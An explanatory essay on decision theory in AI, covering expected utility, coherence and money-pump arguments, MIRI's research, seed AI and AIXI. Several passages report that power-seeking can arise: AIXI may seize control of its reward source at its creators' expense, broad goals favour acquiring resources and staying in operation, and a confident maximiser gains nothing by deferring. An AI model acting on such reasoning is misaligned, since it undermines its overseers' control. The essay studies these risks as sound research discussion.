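# Does general intelligence need decision theory at its core, and should a self-improving AI be allowed to outgrow its creators' model of the world?

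## What is meant by a decision-theoretic core and by a creators' model

Decision theory is the formal study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed most of it during the twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it as an account of what a rational machine would do. That use has led to two disputes. The first is whether a generally intelligent machine, meaning one that can handle roughly the range of problems people can, must have decision theory at its core. The second is whether a self-improving machine, which starts with its builders' model of the world, mistakes included, should be allowed to reason beyond that model, perhaps to conclusions its builders can no longer understand.

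The disputes are connected because a machine that changes itself needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones, and decision theory is the standard account of what makes one option better than another.

### Expected utility, and a reservoir

Most of decision theory rests on a single quantity. An agent can choose among several acts, and each act can lead to several outcomes. The agent has a probability for each outcome and also a number, the outcome's utility, for how much it values that outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is

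EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. In words: multiply the value of every outcome by its probability and add up the products. The rule of choice is to take the act with the highest total.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir. It can hold the water for farms downstream to use in summer, or release it to make room for a flood. Its weather model gives a flood a probability of 0.1. Holding is worth 10 if no flood comes and −50 if one does. Releasing is worth 4 without a flood and 0 with one. Holding scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 and releasing scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, so the program holds the water.

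Now suppose that the true probability is 0.2.

| Act | Value without a flood | Value with a flood | Expected utility at 0.1 | Expected utility at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | −50 | 4 | −2 |
| Release | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The program should have released. It applied the rule correctly but chose an act that is worse by 5.2 on average. The error was in its estimate of 0.1 for the probability of a flood. The two acts score the same when that probability is 3/28, or about 0.107, so an estimate that is only slightly too low can change the decision. The formula can't reveal this error because it takes the probabilities, the utilities and the list of outcomes as inputs, and applying it correctly to a wrong model can give the wrong act.

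The formula also doesn't specify what "if the agent does *a*" means, and decision theorists disagree about it. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it physically causes. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of rules that treat a choice as fixing the output of every copy or prediction of the same computation. The difference doesn't matter for the single reservoir, because nobody is copying or predicting the program. It begins to matter when an identical program with identical readings controls a second dam on the same river. Under CDT, each program treats the other dam's release as something its own gates cannot change, and calculates what its own release would add. Under LDT, each program treats the other's output as the same as its own, so it compares both dams releasing water with both holding it.

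CDT is the dominant theory among working decision theorists, according to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the record of a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and the funder Open Philanthropy. Rice and Manheim (2022) report in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that academic philosophers mostly compare CDT with evidential decision theory, which picks the act that would be the best news about how things will go. They say the MIRI programme instead deals almost entirely with functional decision theory, a member of the LDT family.

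### Three claims about a "core"

The claim that intelligence needs decision theory at its core can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The claim that a machine has a decision-theoretic core can be about its architecture, meaning that part of the machine computes expected utility, or an approximation to it, and uses the result to choose actions. The reservoir program described above is built this way, as is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's incomputable ideal agent, on a vastly larger scale.

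The claim that a machine has a decision-theoretic core can be about its behaviour only. On this reading, an observer could describe the machine's choices as if it had probabilities and utilities and always took the act with the highest score. A second reservoir program could contain just one number, 0.107, and one instruction: hold the water when the forecast probability of a flood is below that number, and otherwise release it. This program stores no utilities and adds nothing up, but it makes the same choice as the first program on every forecast, so someone who watched only the gates could not tell the two apart.

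It can also be a claim that the designers need the theory to understand what they are building. The engineers who wrote the second program presumably got 0.107 from the formula, so they needed decision theory even though their program contains none. But an experienced dam operator might have reached nearly the same number by trial and error over forty years of floods. The behavioural description would then be true, while the claims about architecture and designers would both be false. The architecture can also be present without the behaviour. If the first program had a faulty override that ignored its output one day in five, the machine would still compute expected utility but would no longer reliably act on it.

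Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. We can learn about a system's architecture by reading its program or probing the internal workings of a trained network. A record of its choices is evidence about its behaviour but doesn't settle what its architecture is. To test the claim about designers, we would need to compare how well people build such systems with and without the theory, which is much harder to observe.

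MIRI's work has mostly relied on the claim about designers, though not always in the same form. Its research on "highly reliable agent designs" covers decision theory and related problems, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it and how it should handle mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. Rice and Manheim collected published and informal arguments for this research and found four. The most modest is that the work is of some use, for instance in spotting failures that a flawed decision procedure would cause. A stronger one, made by a number of MIRI staff, is that people are confused about what agency is and have no hope of making advanced AI safe until they are less confused. Proponents compare the present position to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. The third argument is that the research could produce a theory precise enough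 to build an agent from the ground up, so that its operators have a good idea of how it reasons. The fourth is that it could produce a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, including one built by someone else using methods nobody understands.

Rice and Manheim use logic to distinguish building agents from predicting them. Let P(x) stand for "we can understand and predict how the system *x* will act". Researchers need P(x) to hold for some *x* to build an agent from theory, but predicting arbitrary agents is far more demanding because P(x) must hold for every *x*. There is a similar gap in the case for a decision-theoretic core. Building a safe and intelligent machine out of decision theory would show that such a machine can exist, but not that every intelligent machine has to be like it.

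### The creators' model, and three ways out of it

A world-model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses for prediction. The creators' model is the variables, hypotheses and concepts that the designers use to understand the task and its surroundings. In a simple program, the world-model is a copy of the creators' model. The reservoir engineers think that floods depend on rainfall and river level, so they install gauges for both, and the program reasons about those two variables.

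If such a model contains a wrong number, the program may eventually correct it, provided it can revise its estimate using records of past floods and 0.2 is among the values it can consider. Misspecification is a more serious error, in which the truth is not among the hypotheses a learner can consider.

"Thinking outside the creators' model" is as ambiguous as "core". The least alarming sense is that the system uses variables its creators did not supply. For example, the reservoir program might find from satellite pictures that snow depth in the hills predicts spring floods, and add it to its calculations. The engineers had not thought of snow, but they would understand the new variable once they saw it. This program is still confined if a confined system is one that can reason only with variables and hypotheses its creators supplied *or can inspect*.

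A system may also use concepts that its creators cannot inspect. If the program were replaced with a neural network trained on the raw gauge readings, one of the network's internal quantities might rise before a flood without any engineer being able to name it. This could happen without any new source of data. The engineers could still test the network's forecasts by comparing them with the floods that come. By this standard, much existing AI is already outside its creators' model. Rice and Manheim observed in 2022 that mainstream machine-learning models tend to be uninterpretable, and contrasted them with agents built from theory.

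In the hardest sense, the system reaches conclusions its creators cannot check. Suppose the program runs a simulation too long for anyone to follow and predicts that a certain pattern of storms will send water over the dam. The engineers may understand every variable and concept involved, but their records contain no such pattern, and if they wait to see whether the prediction is right, they risk the disaster. They have to trust the program or overrule it, with no independent grounds for either.

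The effect of a restriction depends on these differences. A rule against new variables would have kept snow out of the model, leading to real harm from floods, and would not have affected the opaque network. Requiring legible concepts would rule out the network but not the unverifiable simulation.

### Programs that improve themselves

A self-improving system changes its own program, or designs its successor, to perform better. This goes beyond ordinary learning, such as when the reservoir program raises its estimate from 0.1 to 0.2 after a run of wet years. To improve itself, the program would have to rewrite the routine that computes the estimate.

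Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed improver works on a growing body of material. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire while the brains acquiring it stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the improver itself improves, so each advance can make the next one easier to find. He also noted that once an AI has improved one of its own components, its human designers are no longer the sole cause of that component. This bears directly on the creators' model, because less of the AI comes from its designers as it reworks more of itself.

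The idea began as a practical plan. Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in July 2000. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the founding, he cut an earlier scheme, which had involved starting a whole AI industry, down to three stages of a "seed AI" that a private research team would design. A seed AI is a program made to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. *Seed AI*, an entry in an online reference work, defines it as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", but the 2002 paper is much more cautious. In that paper, the young program works on small parts of itself, and its performance is judged by clear measures that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky set out four stages in the division of labour, starting from a program no more helpful than an optimising compiler (software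 that makes other programs run faster without redesigning them). Even in the fourth stage, the programmers are still better at the work than the program is. He also warned that self-improvement is not a shortcut, because it begins to help only when the program already has some intelligence with which to improve itself.

Yudkowsky's design had five levels of organisation, from code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. Choosing actions by their predicted results was essential, but it was one of many abilities that depended on each other. The plan did not start from decision theory as the secret of intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he called "physics envy", was central to AI's past failures.

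A wrong model also matters more when a program can improve itself, because the program can judge a proposed change only by its present model and rule. If the reservoir program were offered a patch that would make it release the water in every storm season like this one, it would reject the patch because it calculates a loss of 0.4 each time. At the true probability of a flood, the patch would gain 5.2.

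### The main positions

Some hold that general intelligence needs a decision-theoretic core because such intelligence is the ability to choose well under uncertainty, so any machine that has it must compute expected utility or something close to it. Others make no claim about how a machine works internally, but argue that a capable one will come to behave as if it maximised expected utility, because inconsistent preferences would make it lose things it values. A third group argues that designers need to know decision theory, whatever the finished machine contains. Opponents reply that expected utility can be calculated only after someone has supplied the outcomes, probabilities and values, and that intelligence consists largely in supplying them.

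Opinion was divided even among people close to the Singularity Institute. In *Will the emulations save us from the robots*, an online discussion from around 2011, one participant reported that most of those involved thought decision theory was "a very small piece" of the picture. Another leaned the same way but had heard no strong argument for it, and thought it possible that the right decision theory and a few other key pieces would be enough for general intelligence. The thread also includes the view that an AI with a defective decision theory might work perfectly well, but that an AI people could trust with great power ought to have a correct one. These passing forum remarks prove nothing about machines, but they show that someone could work on decision theory without believing that intelligence depends on it.

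In the second dispute, those who would let a system outgrow its creators' model argue that a confined system keeps its creators' errors, including errors nobody has noticed and so nobody can correct by hand. Those who would confine it answer that people who cannot follow a system's reasoning cannot tell a discovery from a mistake, or from the competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A middle group would let the system go beyond what its creators know, but only as fast as people can find ways to check the results.

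## Theorems on whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

The claim that capable machines will come to behave as expected-utility maximisers rests on an argument about exploitation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro sketched it in 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. Bales (2023) set it out premise by premise in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concluded that it fails.

The argument's first premise is that if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades in which it is certain to lose something it values. An agent that can be exploited this way isn't very competent, and developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent. The conclusion is that advanced systems won't be exploitable, and will therefore behave as expected-utility maximisers.

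### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematical part of the argument comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it prefers one of them or it is exactly indifferent.
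- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is.

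Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, gives the result. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *u* that assigns a number to every outcome, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability of ω in lottery L. Each side is an expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures.

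The reservoir program illustrates where the numbers come from. Its best outcome is holding the water when no flood comes, and its worst is holding it when one does. We assign these utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of releasing the water in a dry season is the probability of the best outcome in the gamble between best and worst that the program ranks equally with releasing. Continuity guarantees that this gamble exists. With the values used earlier, the probability is 0.9, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, the value of releasing in a dry season. Independence then allows us to replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. Any lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility, and the program prefers whichever lottery makes that chance larger.

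The theorem therefore constructs utilities from preferences. It takes the probabilities as given and contains nothing about trade, loss or exploitation. Before it can support a prediction about AI, someone has to show that breaking each axiom leaves an agent worse off.

### Money pumps

Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend in this way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with C and £100.

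| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | C | £100 |
| 1 | C and £1 | B | £99 |
| 2 | B and £1 | A | £98 |
| 3 | A and £1 | C | £97 |

The agent has made three trades, each of which it regarded as an improvement, and now has what it started with, less £3. After 33 circuits it will have C and £1. Economists and philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

This simple pump works only on an agent that considers one trade at a time. Suppose the agent knows in advance what the three offers are and that refusing one ends the series. It can work out that it would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with C, and it would rather keep B. It therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second, and finishes with B and £99, which it prefers to its starting position. Philosophers have constructed more elaborate pumps that catch agents with foresight,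 but these rely on further assumptions about how the agent plans.

Violating independence can also expose an agent to a money pump. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, but reverse that preference when each is combined with an even chance of C. It starts with a ticket that gives it A on heads and C on tails, and pays £1 to exchange this for a ticket that gives it B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands heads, it pays another £1 to exchange B for A. It ends up with A less £2, or C less £1, when the original ticket would have given it A or C for nothing.

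*Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains a related result about beliefs, Bruno de Finetti's theorem, in which sure loss is part of the theorem itself. An agent's probability judgements obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 and the chance of no flood at 0.8, and sells tickets that pay £1 on each outcome for 10p and 80p. A customer can buy both tickets for 90p and collect £1 whether or not it floods. De Finetti's theorem constrains only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences, so the argument about advanced AI still needs a money pump for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

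### Continuity, and a penny against any risk

According to Bales, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing to one involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would keep B rather than accept any risk of C. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. This looks odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss.

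Some capable systems might well have preferences like these. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It would assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, so it would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might promise it infinite value in return for £100. But the AI would consider how likely the swindler was to be lying and what else £100 could do towards the same end, and would probably keep its money.

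One repair is to drop the continuity axiom. Mathematicians have models of agents that lack continuity, and even of agents that lack both continuity and completeness, but a model with fewer axioms rules out less behaviour. Bales thinks it may be better to keep continuity while remembering that it is a simplifying assumption.

Some researchers regard departures from the axioms as desirable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares the expected payoffs of a machine that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to someone else. ("Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one thing to matter infinitely more than another, which violates the continuity axiom.) When the other party is rational and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is worth exactly the larger of the other two payoffs. The machine therefore gains nothing by deferring, and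 if deferring has even a slight disadvantage, it does better to decide alone. If that is right, a textbook maximiser that is sure of its values has no reason to consult anyone, and designers may want a different kind of machine.

### Incomplete preferences and subagents

An agent can choose between two options without having ranked them, so the fact that a machine must always choose something does not show that its preferences are complete. Slightly improving one option can reveal whether the agent has ranked them. If it is exactly indifferent between A and B, it will prefer A plus a penny to B. If it has no ranking of A and B, it may still have none after the penny is added.

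*Why Subagents?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom, so it never swaps. No utility function over pizza toppings describes this agent, yet nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. Wentworth proposed describing such an agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function.

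Suppose a reservoir program keeps separate scores for irrigation and fish, with no exchange rate between them. Option A scores 10 for irrigation and 2 for fish, and option B scores 3 and 8. A third option, A−, scores 9 and 2, so it is worse than A. The program has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. If it accepts any trade except for an option it considers worse, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, losing a point of irrigation for nothing. If it instead refuses any trade that lowers either score, it won't swap A for B, and so it avoids this money pump.

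The veto stops the program from ever moving between A and B. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a more flexible rule, under which the program never takes an option that is worse than something it has already turned down. It may swap A for B, but will then refuse A−, which is worse than the A it gave up. Refusing never goes against its preferences, because it had none between B and A−, but it does have to remember what it has turned down. Bales reports Thornley's conclusion that no exploitability argument for completeness works against artificial agents, but suspects that one does succeed if the aim is only to model how a system behaves, rather than how it decides.

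Thornley also objects to calling results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's "coherence theorems" because, he argues, none of them states that an agent must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. One commenter on his essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems* replied that a critic needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing a Dutch book. The dispute over the name matters less than whether incompleteness leaves an agent worse off.

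In *Why Not Subagents?*, four years after his first essay, Wentworth withdrew the claim that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that another available strategy beats. He had come to think that such agents will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers the reservoir program receives. One would add 5 to irrigation and take 1 from fish, and the other would add 5 to fish and take 1 from irrigation. If the irrigation and fish subagents can each veto an offer, the program refuses both and gains nothing. If it commits beforehand to accepting whichever offer comes, it expects to gain 2 on each. Both subagents would agree to this commitment, and the program would then behave as if it maximised the sum of the two scores.

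In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepted that the veto rule can lead to dominated strategies, but attributed this to the rule judging each trade separately rather than to incompleteness. A program that compares whole plans would accept both offers and could still have no ranking of A and B.

Elementary geometry shows that both men have a point. If the program can randomise between plans, then any plan that no other plan beats will maximise some weighted sum of the two scores. So an observer who sees the finished plan can always supply a utility function that fits it, as Wentworth's argument requires. But usually several plans are unbeaten, each with different weights, and the program may pick any of them. The weights describe the plan it chose, and needn't have existed anywhere before it chose.

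### Would an advanced system avoid exploitation?

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, the argument would still need the premise that advanced AI will not be exploitable. Developers will select the systems that work best and will increasingly use AI to improve AI, so AI systems will face strong pressure to be competent. Bales accepts this but doubts that the pressure will produce systems that obey the axioms.

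Successful institutions routinely violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have transitive preferences, but the board, voting by majority, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, presumably because the danger from such cycles is small in practice or because voting has other benefits. Bales admits that this evidence is only suggestive. He also cites findings that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than humans do, perhaps because more intelligent creatures have more complicated preferences and so more opportunities for inconsistency.

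Immunity to money pumps benefits an agent only if there is someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods in question. People can also take advantage of an agent with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market. However, Bales notes that an adversary who obtained an AI's source code might find certain kinds of exploitation much easier than they would be with a human victim.

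Immunity also takes effort and computation. The effort spent on making preferences consistent could instead go towards teaching the system about finance, which might protect it better. Computation is a harder limit, because calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is intractable. The AI researcher Pei Wang bases a much broader objection to decision theory on this difficulty. A system that merely behaved as if it had done the calculation would face the same problem, because always giving the right answers amounts to solving it. A system can use a coarser description, which loses detail, or an approximation, which loses exactness.

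Finally, Bales finds it unclear that a self-improving AI with inconsistent preferences would make them consistent. Early versions of the argument relied on AIs doing so. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that is like itself except that it prefers A to C. The successor will pay to have A instead of C. The first AI prefers C, so by its preferences the successor is paying to be worse off. Any change that breaks the cycle will overturn one of the AI's present preferences, so the AI may have a reason to leave the cycle alone.

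He replaces the original premise with a more modest claim, that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximisation than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious danger. The claim leaves open how close it will get.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if the argument succeeded, there would be a further problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by defining a utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the system takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. For example, the reservoir program with the faulty override that ignores its calculations one day in five maximises a utility function that values opening and closing the gates on exactly the days when it opens and closes them.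 So if we know only that a system maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything about it.

The same trick undermines the evidence of a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem circular, but it may value a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. In that case, it got what it wanted at every step, and each swap was worth a penny to it. The sequence is a loss only if we assume that the agent cares about fruit and pennies but not about dates. The theorem can't justify that assumption, because the list of outcomes is one of its inputs.

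Economists who test for rationality get round this by fixing the outcomes in advance. *Revealed Rationality* proposes evaluating AI models with results that include Sydney Afriat's theorem about purchases from a budget. Suppose that water costs £1 a unit and fertiliser £2, and a model spends £5 on one unit of water and two of fertiliser. It could have had two units of water and one of fertiliser for £4. Then the prices swap. Now it spends £5 on two units of water and one of fertiliser, although its earlier basket would have cost £4. No utility function that always rises with the quantity of goods can fit both purchases. A later theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito extends this kind of test to beliefs and preferences together, using choices among investments. A model can fail these tests, so passing them is informative, but only because of the tester's assumptions. Without the assumption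 that more is better, a utility function that gives every basket the same score fits any purchases.

Researchers make similar decisions when they apply the theory to existing AI. For example, *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits language models' preferences between stated outcomes and calls those preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive.

### Why utility maximisation may still be a good model

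Defenders of the original argument have mostly replied that it was about systems that pursue goals in the world, and that utility maximisation is a good approximation for those systems even if no theorem requires it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence pushes agents towards it. Because she is claiming a tendency, a counterexample like the faulty override doesn't refute her argument.

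Training is the most plausible source of such a force. Levine points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, has a built-in objective because it scores their actions with a numerical reward. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot on the number of parcels it delivers per hour. Carrying a parcel round in a circle lowers its score, so training will tend to remove the circles even if no swindler exploits them. The reward also fixes what counts as a loss, which the theorem couldn't do. But the robot may not want a high score. Levine cites experiments in which trained agents pursued something other than their reward, particularly in surroundings unlike those they were trained in. Training may therefore produce an approximate maximiser whose utility function nobody intended.

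To make useful predictions, we would need to know something about that function. Bales suggests studying present techniques, on the assumption that future systems will be developed from them, or arguing that successful agents will have fairly simple utility functions because these are easier to compute. A system that gained 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would plausibly benefit from acquiring resources and staying in operation, whatever its original purpose. But this worrying conclusion depends on the goal being broad, which the four axioms don't imply.

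### From behaviour to what is inside

Some newer theorems show what can be inferred about an agent's world-model from its choices. Levine describes one by Richens and Everitt. It assumes that we know the agent's utility function and that the agent chooses nearly optimally however an experimenter alters its surroundings. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices alone are enough to work out an approximate causal model of everything that bears on its utility.

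The method is to find the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent wants to cure patients and has two medicines. The first cures 60% of all patients, and the second helps only those with a certain hidden condition. The experimenter gradually raises the share of patients who have the condition. If the agent switches to the second medicine when that share reaches 75%, it is acting as if the second medicine cures 80% of the patients who have the condition, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. With enough switching points, the experimenter can work out the whole model.

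The result depends on knowing the utility function, because otherwise many different pairings of a goal with a world-model fit the same behaviour. As Levine notes, the theorem also doesn't establish how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all. Similarly, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constrains the choices of any agent that satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't establish whether that agent's mind contains a utility function.

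## Formal agents built on decision theory, and whether they could repair it themselves

AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically in 2000, has decision theory at its core by definition. Nobody can build AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, has unlimited time to compute, and makes the best possible use of whatever it observes.

Hutter began *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* with the difficulty that the reservoir program ran into. An agent can use decision theory to choose the best act if it knows the true probabilities, but agents rarely know them. He therefore combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method, which learns the probabilities from experience.

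### AIXI's formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its history is the list of all its actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that specifies what to do after any history. AIXI follows the policy

AIXI = argmax_π Σ_t Σ_h γ_t r_t ξ(h|π)

where:

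- argmax_π means "the policy π that makes the rest of the expression largest";
- t is the number of the step, and h runs over all possible histories of t steps;
- r_t is the reward at the last step of h;
- γ_t is a discount, which usually gives later rewards less weight (the discounts must have a finite total, or the sum could be infinite);
- ξ(h|π) is the probability, by AIXI's own estimate, that following π will produce the history h.

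This is the expected-utility formula again, with histories as the outcomes and the discounted total of rewards as the utility. What sets AIXI apart is ξ, which is itself a weighted sum:

ξ(h|π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(h|π)

Here ν runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. ν(h|π) is the probability of the history in that environment, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI considers every computable hypothesis but favours simple ones.

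Suppose AIXI had only two hypotheses about the reservoir. The probability of a flood each season is 0.1 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The second requires a program four bits longer, so the first starts with 16 times the weight, and the overall probability of a flood is (16 × 0.1 + 0.2)/17, or about 0.106. This is just below the 0.107 at which the two acts score the same, so the agent holds the water. If a flood then comes, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of a flood under that hypothesis. The ratio of the weights falls from 16:1 to 8:1, which raises the probability of another flood to about 0.111. The agent has now corrected its model without help from an engineer, and it releases the water next season.

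The full formula also takes account of the distant future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses action 1 or 2 at every step and receives a reward equal to the number it chose, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount is 1/2 at the first step and halves at each later step.

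| Step | Discount | Value of always choosing 1 | Chance of still running after always choosing 2 | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| All steps | | 1 | | 2/3 |

The two policies are equally good at the first step. The cautious one is better overall because the agent is more likely to be there to collect later rewards.

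### What the definition establishes

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, favoured an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to perform well in a large range of environments. His formal measure is based on the same idea, and AIXI is the agent that scores highest on it. He argued that abilities such as planning, learning and creativity emerge from the formula, and that logical deduction plays no fundamental part in it.

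AIXI shows that a precise definition of general intelligence can have decision theory at its centre. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence needs decision theory, because Hutter measures intelligence by expected reward, so the highest-scoring agent must be one that maximises expected reward. Someone who thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to cope with too little time and memory could accept all of Hutter's mathematics and still reject his definition.

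AIXI is incomputable, so limits on time and memory don't apply to it. Calculating ξ exactly would require knowing which programs run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Hutter also defined a computable version, which he argued is better than any other agent limited to *t* steps of computation per action and a program *l* bits long. It tries every program up to that length, which takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^*l* is roughly 10^30.

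Researchers have built much cruder approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules, and he regarded this as a practical breakthrough. The result is evidence that one program can learn several small games, but each approximation leaves out most of the hypotheses and planning that make AIXI optimal.

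### An agent outside its world

AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment but isn't part of it. All its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. By the definition given earlier, AIXI is misspecified about any world in which it exists.

Suppose the computer that controls the reservoir is in a pump house below the dam. An engineer would know that a flood could destroy the computer and leave the gates uncontrolled. AIXI could learn that rising water tends to come before odd sensor readings, but it can't represent the computer as the thing doing its reasoning. It might learn to avoid minor damage by suffering some, but it can't learn this way from damage that destroys it.

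The wider problem, which researchers call embedded agency, is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, is larger than it, and can change it. It also affects how AIXI deals with copies of itself. If two identical AIXI agents each controlled a dam on the same river, neither could represent the other exactly, let alone work out that they would make the same choice. AIXI also cannot choose to rewrite its own formula, because it calculates its future actions by assuming that it will keep following that formula.

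### Utilities other than reward

AIXI receives its reward from outside, so it has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite an argument that this could lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Their extension of AIXI replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that can score the agent's whole history in almost any way the designers like.

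The utility function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history almost determines the utility of the whole history. (This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.) Without this kind of continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing.

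Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, so its probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, and consider an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know. The interpretation can change the agent's decision. Suppose the reservoir agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to a dry season and 0.05 to a flood, with 0.1 missing.

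| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Value of holding | Value of releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction ends, at a utility of 0 | 6 | 3.4 | Hold |
| Scale up the other probabilities to total 1 | 6.67 | 3.78 | Hold |
| Assume the worst | 1 | 3.4 | Release |

If an agent's lowest possible reward is 0, death and the worst case are equivalent, because both mean no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that the pessimistic rule also has a technical advantage. Under suitable conditions, a program can keep improving its estimate of a policy's value, approaching the true value from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail if rewards can be negative. They accept that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

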